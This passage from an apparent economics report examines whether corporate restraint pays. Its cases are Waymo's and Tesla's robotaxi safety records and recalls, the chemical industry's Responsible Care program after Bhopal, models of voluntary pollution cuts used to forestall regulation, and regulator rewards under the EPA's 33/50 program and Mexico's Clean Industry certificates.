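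Waymo's service is now large. The company reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

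Waymo also publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The law requires it to report its crashes to NHTSA, but it publishes the comparison voluntarily. It calculates the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and miles driven in its main cities, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Because roughly 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, Waymo raises the human rate for all injuries to compensate, but it doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

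| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Chance alone can't explain the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85 percent below the human figure.

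The comparison has two main weaknesses. The average human driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating the average is easier than beating a sober driver in a new car. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst trouble.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

A recall of a self-driving car is usually a software update. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes with obstacles, according to the Miami Herald. A more serious problem began that September, when an update changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because their software wrongly identified them as blocking a priority vehicle.

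Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said its cars now did better than humans around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents that month (Axios (2025), *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The NTSB opened its own investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it (Coglianese (2026), *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo replied that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, much faster than its car did (Education Week, 2026).

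In two cases that led to recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a complete fix. After a car drove onto a flooded road, Waymo told NHTSA that it had limited where and in what weather its cars could run while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May it took its cars off freeways because they had been entering construction zones. Waymo said it had done so voluntarily and had told state and federal regulators, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). A recall followed in June, Waymo's sixth by the article's count.

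The freeway pause, which lasted until the end of July, offers a rare chance to estimate the cost of delay (D). Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, down from a peak of 330,400 in April. If the pause caused the whole drop for ten weeks, and a ride brings in $20, Waymo lost about $8.5 million. The pause would have been worth that loss if it cut the risk of a $10 billion disaster by at least about one chance in 1,200. This estimate leaves out rides in other states and any growth that Waymo missed, but even a loss ten times larger would be less than 1% of the cost of the disaster.

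But the pause didn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt. Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it showed that it had fixed the problem, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then left freeways in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

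Waymo lost only its freeway service, while Cruise lost all of its service. Waymo may have been treated more mildly because it was open with regulators, and nobody was hurt in its freeway incidents. The DMV also had more options than in 2023, because it gained new enforcement tools in April 2026, according to a background paper for the California State Assembly (2026).

### Other explanations for Waymo's success

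Waymo's parent, Alphabet, funded it for more than a decade before it had much revenue, and Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. GM also spent heavily on Cruise, more than $10 billion, but stopped funding it when things went badly.

Success also makes restraint easier to justify. If a disaster could destroy a company worth $126 billion, a delay costing $2 billion pays off if it cuts that risk by just 1.6 percentage points, compared with 20 points for Cruise. Some of Waymo's present caution may therefore be a result of its success rather than a cause.

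Three firms are also a small sample. If each had an even chance of a disaster however careful it was, the pattern we see, with disasters at Uber and Cruise and none at Waymo, would still turn up one time in eight. The crash comparison is much stronger evidence that Waymo's cars are safe, but it can't show that moving slowly made them safe or made Waymo more money than a faster launch would have.

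### Tesla's faster route

Tesla is trying a cheaper and faster route. Its robotaxis rely on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee riding in each car, and Tesla has since removed the employee from many of them. Its robotaxis had driven more than 1 million unsupervised miles by early September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). For one week in October, they drove more miles than Waymo's cars in Austin, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

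The early safety results are mixed. Tesla's new two-seat Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The crash rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven, and the count may include minor bumps. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, finds that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles driven. In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis speed in school zones. The NHTSA file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries.

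So far Tesla has avoided a disaster like Cruise's, but it hasn't driven far enough for that to mean much. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a million miles would produce about 0.2 of them, so an average human driver would probably have a clean record too. To be 95 percent confident of beating that rate, a company with no serious crashes needs m million miles, where

e^(−0.21 × m) = 0.05

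which gives m ≈ 14. At the pace Tesla kept up between late July and early September, about 100,000 miles a week, that would take more than two and a half years, though less if the fleet keeps growing.

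## Responsible Care: protecting the chemical industry's shared reputation

In the 1980s most Americans couldn't tell one chemical company from another, so a disaster at one hurt the rest. Riders can tell a Waymo from a Tesla, so each company's reputation depends largely on its own safety record.

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, more than in any other industrial accident on record. Many thousands more people were injured. Americans had some reason to worry about their own plants. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) reports that 17 accidents in the United States between 1964 and 1989 released toxic chemicals in estimated amounts and strengths greater than Bhopal's, though none killed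 people on that scale.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the share with an unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent, according to trade association figures in King and Lenox (2000), *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Bhopal may not explain the whole fall, because the figures start four years before it and don't show when opinion changed. But people clearly blamed the industry as a whole. Only those who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies.

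Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but his rivals agreed. A vice-president of Dow Chemical later recalled that the company had learned from Bhopal that even a good record of its own wouldn't protect it from another firm's accident.

### Why one firm's accident hurts the others

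Outsiders can't see how well a company runs its chemical plants, so when one explodes, they take it as a sign of what might happen at similar plants. The US government couldn't work out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. After Bhopal, according to a trade magazine that Barnett and King quote, insurers were ready to turn away any business that involved chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public. The head of Canada's chemical trade association complained that if a paint company or a plating shop made a mistake, the next day's headlines would blame chemicals. Other industries have the same problem. Barnett and King note that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company making the recall.

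Improving the industry's reputation helps every firm in it, including those that did nothing. Suppose the improvement is worth B to all the firms together and costs c. A firm with a share s of the industry would gain by paying the whole cost itself only if

s × B > c

Suppose a safety improvement is worth $100 million to the whole industry and costs $15 million. A firm with 20 percent of the industry gets $20 million of the benefit, so it comes out $5 million ahead even if it pays the full cost. A firm with 1 percent gets only $1 million, so it would never pay for the improvement alone and does best to free ride on the big firm's spending. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about groups in general. King and Lenox apply it to firms like DuPont, which have enough at stake in the industry's reputation that joining a program makes sense whatever the others do.

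Companies with well-known brands have more at stake than their size suggests, because customers know whom to avoid. Diversified companies have less at stake. General Electric, for example, had a large chemical business in the 1990s, but few people thought of it as a chemical company.

Firms can also free-ride from inside the program. Dirty firms may be especially keen to join because they gain the most from looking like their cleaner rivals. Once membership has eased the pressure on them, they may spend less on safety than before. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Insurers face both, and membership works a little like insurance, because after an accident a member can cite the code it signed as evidence that it took care, possibly in court as well as in the newspapers. This protection lasts only as long as outsiders can't tell the good members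 from the bad ones.

### What members promised

Canada's chemical producers started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 members in the late 1990s, who accounted for most of the industry's output.

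Members signed ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning and contact with local communities, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which meant helping suppliers and customers handle chemicals safely. Together, the codes listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes prescribed practices but set no performance targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet it by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Signing the codes therefore cost little, and only firms that then spent money on safer or cleaner plants were showing restraint.

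Enforcement was weak too, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature, but no outsider checked it. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the 1990s, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. In 1996 it added a voluntary review by other members, who checked whether a firm had suitable management systems but not how much it polluted or whether it had broken the law.

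After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could rely on the federal regulator to help it enforce its standards. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

### Did members pollute less?

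To test whether the codes changed anything, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories have reported their emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, until 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so arsenic counted 5,000 times as much per pound.

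They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit each year. They scored each plant by comparing its emissions with this estimate, and a plant that emitted more counted as dirtier than its peers. They averaged the scores of a firm's plants to get a score for the firm.

In 1990 only 130 of the firms belonged to the program, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. Firms were more likely to be members if they were bigger, specialized in chemicals or had well-known names, as the DuPont argument predicts. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which companies they recognized. But members were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, as one would expect if some of them wanted to use membership to hide poor performance.

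Members didn't improve faster than non-members after that. In King and Lenox's simpler model, they improved more slowly. In a stricter model that controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the program did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped members improve faster.

Looking only at members would have made the program seem much more successful. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement. The industry also improved faster after 1990 than before, but only because non-members sped up while members kept their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to firms outside the program. If so, the program reduced pollution at the firms that had not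 joined.

Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier in these results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the stricter model depended on the few plants whose owners joined or left during the period. It also relied on plants' own reports of how their output changed, which are unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

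Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to address the selection effect. A firm joins or stays out as a whole, so what happens at one of its plants can bring the others into the program. In their example, Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because Dow has to do that work anyway, joining becomes cheaper, and its Louisiana plant then enters the program for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar plants of non-members should isolate the program's effect.

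The final estimates cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no average change in air pollution relative to plant size in most models and a rise of 7 to 9 percent in some. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant affects pollution at another only through the program. If cleaner technology spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, the program would look better than it was, so that can't explain the rise. But if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution there would rise with or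 without Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks on their instruments reduce this worry but don't remove it. Neither research team found a reduction in pollution at members' plants.

### Why accidents were different

The same two researchers found a large reduction in accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, also from 1988 to 2001. This time their instrument was regulatory pressure over pollution, which might push a firm to join but shouldn't affect accidents directly. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent.

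Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the program gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents, less than a quarter of the instrument-based estimate. Matching doesn't account for unmeasured differences such as good management. But the instrument is invalid if firms under pressure over pollution also replace old equipment or store fewer toxic chemicals, since either change would prevent accidents too.

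Another of their estimates also suggests that the larger figure is imprecise. They found a fall of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents that involved process safety or broke the program's codes. These should be only some of the accidents, yet they fell by almost twice as much as the total. The lower figure of 0.66 is safer to use, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that even a fall of that size saved $180 million a year. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the yearly losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion, so the saving would equal about 4 to 6 percent of those losses.

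The most likely reason Responsible Care prevented accidents but failed to cut pollution is that accidents cost the firm money. Barnett and King found that an accident with an average number of injuries, about 3.5, took roughly 1.4 percent off the responsible firm's share price within five days. If a worker died, the firm lost a further 2.6 percent. Legal pollution mostly harms the neighbors, and it rarely makes the news. A manager who went to one of the association's workshops and learned a better way to prevent explosions had good reason to use it, whereas one who learned a better way to cut emissions often had to pay for it and got little back.

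The break-even condition makes the same prediction. With 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a firm worth $500 million with ten plants would avoid one accident about every 15 years. If each accident would have cost 1.4 percent of the firm's value, or $7 million, the firm saves about $460,000 a year. The higher estimate of 2.99 fewer accidents gives about $2.1 million. Either amount could pay for some training and better maintenance, but probably not for rebuilding a plant.

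### The association's reply

The association's own evidence was mostly about effort. Members gave thousands of plant tours, held workshops and met local officials, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved its emergency center, which connects fire crews with experts on the chemicals they face. Some of the outreach reassured people. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said "I don't harbor the fears that I had", although he still didn't expect the industry to be safe all the time. None of this shows how members compared with other firms.

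Member firms did not always defend the program well either. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, a spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a paper company and member of the program, said the company believed in the program's goals, but she couldn't give specifics about how it complied. The Environmental Working Group, a nonprofit, called the program ineffective.

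Industry leaders had already said publicly in 1998 that the program's results were disappointing. According to Barnett and King, the program later got new leadership, partly because of the published studies, and the association reportedly disciplined some lax members.

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors. The system started in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors visited each firm's headquarters and some of its plants.

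The association had another reason to change the program. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13 percent of the activities in the original codes in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. By then, a member that followed the old codes was mostly just obeying the law, and companies had begun to distance themselves from the program.

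Critics had asked for outside audits, so the audits are a good test of whether weak enforcement had been the problem. In a preliminary draft, Vidovic and colleagues compared 409 members' plants with 526 others from 1996 to 2010, before and after the audits began. Members' plants had always emitted more than the others, but the gap narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant after the audits began, so at first glance the audits seemed to work.

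But this comparison is misleading, because a plant that starts with higher emissions cuts a larger amount for the same percentage fall. If one plant goes from 200 tons to 160 and another from 100 to 80, the gap shrinks by 20 tons although both have cut their emissions by a fifth. In percentage terms, members' emissions fell no faster than other plants' after 2005. Models that adjusted for differences between plants and years gave only weak signs of an effect, mostly in 2009 and 2010. Audits may take several years to work, but the deep recession around that time may also have affected the two groups differently.

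Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found that audits had no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

The auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting goals and checking its progress, but they didn't require it to emit less. This makes the result less surprising and leaves open whether audits of actual emissions, with penalties for missing a target, would have worked better.

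### What members earned

Opinion polls can't show whether the program repaired the industry's reputation, because the association's figures stop in 1990, a year after it began. Share prices are more useful. Kalra and colleagues found that Bhopal caused only a temporary loss in the share prices of other chemical producers. But the disaster may have made investors more nervous about every later accident.

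Barnett and King tested this with 735 firms that had chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries, and kept 92 in which someone was hurt or killed and the firm had no other big news at the time. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they added up the abnormal returns of all the other firms over the next five days.

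Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent, close to the average loss over the whole period for the firms that had the accidents. After the program began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

The timing alone proves little, because investors might have forgotten about Bhopal. Barnett and King checked for this and found that the time since Bhopal explained nothing extra. Another possible explanation is the Toxics Release Inventory, which began in 1987 and gave the public much more information about what every plant was releasing, so a later accident may have been less of a shock.

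However, the improvement came from accidents at member firms doing less harm to other firms. The inventory can't easily explain this because it covered non-members too. Before the program, an accident at a member firm hurt other firms more than an accident at a non-member did, by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the model. The program reduced the harm from members' accidents by 1.1 to 1.5 points, which roughly eliminated the difference.

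Barnett and King think communication explains this. Neighbors, officials and investors who already know a plant's risks learn less from an accident, and other members can help answer questions quickly. They didn't measure how much members communicated, so this is an informed guess. If they are right, the program protected the industry's reputation without making its plants any cleaner.

Members got no more of this protection than non-members. When a firm had an accident, the shares of members and non-members fell by about the same amount. Barnett and King compare the members to neighbors who build walls to keep their own cattle in. A firm was protected from other firms' accidents by their membership, not its own, so the roughly 1,400 firms outside the program could benefit without joining.

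Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data to test why firms stayed in Responsible Care. His evidence suggested that they stayed to keep alive a program that benefits the whole industry, rather than to get something non-members don't. Members did get at least one private benefit. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that they had fewer planned inspections, though no lower chance of an inspection overall. Barnett and King also found signs that the firms most inclined to join were the ones that suffered most from other firms' accidents.

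For a large company, paying to keep the program going can make sense. If membership cost a $10 billion company $10 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one $110 million loss every 11 years. But the company's membership helps prevent that loss only if it keeps other firms in the program. DuPont's departure might have led others to leave, so DuPont had a reason to stay even without any other benefit. A $50 million firm would lose only $550,000 from the same accident, and few others would leave if it did.

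## Restraint and the law: forestalling regulation or asking for it

Responsible Care gave chemical companies an argument against new rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) repeats an account that by 1990, months after the American program began, Union Carbide had cited it as a reason not to adopt stricter environmental practices. This is pre-emption by self-regulation, one form of regulatory favour (R).

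A firm can also profit by asking for a rule that raises its rivals' costs. It has to be better prepared for the rule than its competitors, whereas a firm trying to prevent a rule has to satisfy the people who would press for it.

### Volunteering to keep a rule away

The model that Maxwell and colleagues published in 2000 has three moves. First, the firms in an industry decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They can't reverse this decision, perhaps because they have already built cleaner factories.

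Next, citizens see the cut and decide whether to lobby for more. To lobby, they have to learn how the pollution affects them, find each other, agree on what to ask for, and spend money on influencing officials. If they lobby, the firms lobby against them, and the government sets a rule whose strictness depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the firms make and sell their products at a cost that reflects both the voluntary and the compulsory cuts.

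Citizens benefit as much from a ton of pollution cut voluntarily as from a ton cut by law, but they have to pay for a campaign to get the law. Firms can therefore cut somewhat less than the law would require, and citizens will still prefer not to campaign for it.

Suppose citizens value each ton cut at $1 million, and each ton costs the industry $400,000 to cut. If the firms do nothing, citizens lobby and get a rule that cuts 40 tons. The campaign costs citizens $16 million and the firms $2 million. Citizens end up $24 million better off, and the firms lose $18 million, including the $16 million they spend on the cuts.

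Now suppose the firms first cut V tons voluntarily, and each of these tons takes 0.8 tons off any later rule. A campaign would then bring the total cut to 40 + 0.2V tons. If K is the cost of the campaign to citizens in millions of dollars, they stay out when

V ≥ 40 + 0.2V − K

which means that the firms must volunteer at least (40 − K) / 0.8 tons. With K at 16, that is 30 tons. The firms pay $12 million instead of $18 million, and citizens are $30 million better off instead of $24 million. The air is dirtier than under the rule, but both sides gain because neither has paid for a campaign.

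The outcome depends heavily on how much it costs citizens to lobby:

| Citizens' cost of lobbying | What the firms do | Tons cut | Citizens' net gain | Firms' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Wait for the rule | 40 | $38 million | $18 million |
| $8 million | Volunteer | 40 | $40 million | $16 million |
| $16 million | Volunteer | 30 | $30 million | $12 million |
| $24 million | Volunteer | 20 | $20 million | $8 million |
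| $40 million or more | Nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 |

When lobbying costs citizens only $2 million, the firms would have to volunteer 47.5 tons to keep them from lobbying. That would cost the firms $19 million, more than fighting the citizens would, so they don't volunteer. Both sides end up worse off than when lobbying costs $8 million, which is why Maxwell and colleagues are wary of governments paying citizens' groups to take part in politics. When lobbying is so expensive that citizens would never try it, the firms do nothing. This is the likely outcome for dangers that ordinary people find hard to understand.

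### When society loses

In the example, a campaign would end with a total cut of 46 tons if firms had already volunteered 30, compared with 40 if they had volunteered nothing. Citizens who decline to campaign after the firms' offer must therefore be at least as well off as they would have been without it. Maxwell and colleagues show that this result holds more generally if spending by one side has little effect on how well the other side's spending works.

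Citizens can lose if voluntary cuts weaken their threat to lobby for a rule. Suppose legislators take small voluntary cuts as proof that the industry can regulate itself, so that each ton cut voluntarily lowers the rule's requirement by 1.5 tons. Then a voluntary cut of 16 tons is enough to keep citizens from lobbying, and they are $8 million worse off than if the firms had done nothing and citizens had lobbied. The firms save $11.6 million, so the two groups together still gain. If each voluntary ton lowers the requirement by three tons, the firms need to cut only 8 tons, and the two groups together are $1.2 million worse off than under the rule.

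Even when both sides gain, the result can be far from the best one for society. In the example, cutting a ton of pollution is worth more than twice what it costs, so society would want much larger cuts than either the rule or the firms' offer provides. The model also includes only people who could lobby. If the pollution drifts abroad or harms people decades later, the firms can offer local citizens enough to keep them from lobbying while everyone else still bears the damage.

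Firms also find it harder to prevent a rule when they act separately. Suppose ten equal firms have agreed to cut three tons each, at a cost of $1.2 million per firm, and one drops out. Citizens then campaign and win a rule requiring another 18.4 tons of cuts, split equally among the ten firms. The firm that dropped out pays about $740,000 for its share and $200,000 for lobbying, so it saves about $260,000 by breaking the agreement. The other nine pay for both their voluntary cuts and their shares of the required ones.

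Firms that cannot bind each other can still hold off a rule if the total cut needed is small enough. Each firm then knows that refusing to cut its share would bring on the rule, so it does better by cutting. In the example, this works only if lobbying costs citizens more than about $19 million, compared with $4 million if the firms can bind each other. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition law should let firms coordinate on voluntary cuts.

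### Did the threat of a rule make firms cleaner?

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals whose releases were largely unregulated. American factories cut their releases of these chemicals by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The Toxics Release Inventory, first published in 1989, made it much easier for citizens to find out what local plants were releasing.

Cuts like these could have many causes, so they also compared states. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of residents who belonged to either of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might affect who joins, they predicted membership from other facts about each state, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower toxic releases per dollar of output from the main polluting industries.

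This fits the model but doesn't prove it. For example, states with more graduates may also have newer factories, which would make them cleaner even without a threat of regulation.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, is a useful test of whether restraint forestalls regulation, because the industry had a strong motive to keep laws away and an association that could coordinate its members. The program failed to prevent new rules. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require limits on 189 toxic air pollutants and told two agencies to write rules for preventing chemical accidents.

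Congress did not overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main law on chemicals themselves, until 2016. Responsible Care may have helped delay the overhaul, but Congress had already gone 13 years without one before the program existed.

The industry did better on security, at least for a while. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Senate committee approved a bill to make chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists. In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council added a security code to Responsible Care, and the bill stalled. But the industry had also lobbied hard against the bill, so nobody can say how much the code contributed. The Coast Guard later accepted the code as one way for waterfront plants to comply with a port-security law.

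The delay lasted only a few years. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate high-risk plants. By then the association supported a federal law. Its members had already paid for fences, guards and security reviews, and a law would make companies outside the association pay for them too.

### What volunteers got from inspectors

Firms can free-ride on one another's efforts to prevent a rule. But inspectors can reserve leniency for firms that volunteer, which gives each firm its own reason to do so.

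The best-studied example is 33/50, a program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. The EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined. Nobody could enforce their pledges. The EPA said joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning volunteers would get no relief from normal inspections and penalties.

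Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether that was true by following 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. The volunteers were much larger than other firms to begin with, averaging about 34,000 employees compared with 5,000. They had also faced more enforcement, with 42 percent subject to an action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10 percent of other firms. Innes and Sam adjusted for size, past releases, past violations and local conditions. They also looked for signs that unmeasured differences explained the results and found none.

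They estimate that by 1995 joining had cut a plant's yearly chance of inspection by 26 percent and of enforcement action by 44 percent. In a typical year, about 30 percent of the plants in their data were inspected and about 7 percent faced an enforcement action. Over ten years, a company with ten plants would therefore expect about eight fewer inspections and three fewer enforcement actions.

That is a modest reward unless the enforcement actions are serious. If the average action costs $500,000 in legal fees, repairs and penalties, the company saves about $150,000 a year. Most actions are minor notices that cost much less, but Innes and Sam mention recent cases in one EPA region that cost more than $130 million.

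The simple averages show the same pattern, but more weakly. The share of volunteers' plants inspected in a given year fell from 32.3 percent before the program to 30.2 percent after it began, while at other firms it rose from 25.4 to 28.2 percent. Enforcement actions became more common for both groups. The increase was smaller for volunteers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The main estimates depend on how well the statistical model adjusts for the volunteers' much larger size.

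Firms seem to have joined partly to get relief from regulators. A recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Firms in states with many Sierra Club members were also more likely to join, as the pre-emption model predicts. Selling directly to consumers made no clear difference, apparently because firms didn't expect consumers to pay for cleaner air in places where they don't live.

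It is less clear how much restraint firms had to show to get lighter enforcement. Innes and Sam credit the program with cutting volunteers' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, but 70 to 85 percent of the effect came in the first year. Few companies can redesign a factory that quickly, so some had probably planned the cuts before they signed up. Innes and Sam also cite an earlier study in which the program's effect on pollution disappeared after accounting for the general trend. If that study is right, firms earned lighter enforcement mostly for promising what they were going to do anyway.

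Regulators can also reward careful firms with faster permits. Decker (2003), in *Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting*, studied how long American agencies took to issue air and water permits for major projects. Companies with fewer violations got their permits sooner. For changes to an existing plant, officials looked mainly at whether the company had obeyed the law, and voluntary cuts in pollution counted for little. Voluntary cuts mattered for new plants, which had no record of their own.

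Getting a permit faster can be worth much more to a company than avoiding an inspection. If a new plant will earn $2 million a month, getting the permit two months early is worth about $4 million. But a company builds new plants only occasionally, and to get the faster permit it must have cut its pollution well before it applies.

The evidence from other programs is mixed even on inspections. Decker (2005), in *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?*, found that state regulators made fewer visits to plants with low toxic releases per unit of output in only two of four frequently inspected industries.

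### Mexico's Clean Industry certificate

Since 1994, Mexico has explicitly offered plants a break from inspections in return for voluntary environmental audits. A plant can hire an independent auditor from a government list, fix whatever the auditor finds, and receive a Clean Industry certificate. The environmental agency then leaves it out of inspections for at least two years. The program is still running, and Mexico Business News reported in December 2025 that 33 oil and gas sites had received Clean Industry or similar certificates.

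A plant can earn a certificate just by meeting existing pollution standards, so having one doesn't show restraint in the full sense. But when inspections are rare, many plants can break the law without being caught, so paying an auditor to check compliance is a real choice.

Foster and Guttierez, in *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, tested whether investors valued the certificates by running an event study on 25 dates between 2003 and 2007 when plants belonging to four listed companies received one. On those days, the companies' shares returned about 0.8 percent more than usual. A company worth $1 billion would gain $8 million, probably far more than an audit costs. But with only four companies the result is fragile, and a one-day rise can't show whether investors expected fewer fines, more customers or something else.

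*Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues, 2010) used a much larger sample of more than 100,000 plants. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to join, so the program attracted some of the dirty plants it most needed to reach. After plants left the program, however, regulators did not fine them at a substantially lower rate than other plants, which suggests that the reward and the better behaviour lasted only about as long as the certificate.

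In an earlier analysis of about 60,000 plants, Blackman and colleagues found that plants selling abroad or to government suppliers were also more likely to join. This suggests that some joined for market access as well as relief from inspectors.

The certificates also affected plants that didn't have one. Foster and Guttierez argue that certification showed the agency which plants could comply cheaply. It no longer had to inspect those plants, so it could inspect the others more often. Inspections increased most in industries where they had already been common. A firm that certified therefore avoided inspections and made them more likely for its uncertified competitors.

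### Gaining from a rule

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy of raising rivals' costs in 1983. A rule that makes every firm's product more expensive usually raises the market price too. A firm gains if the price rises by more than its own costs do, as long as it doesn't lose too many sales:

gain = (ΔP − Δc) × q − lost profit on lost sales

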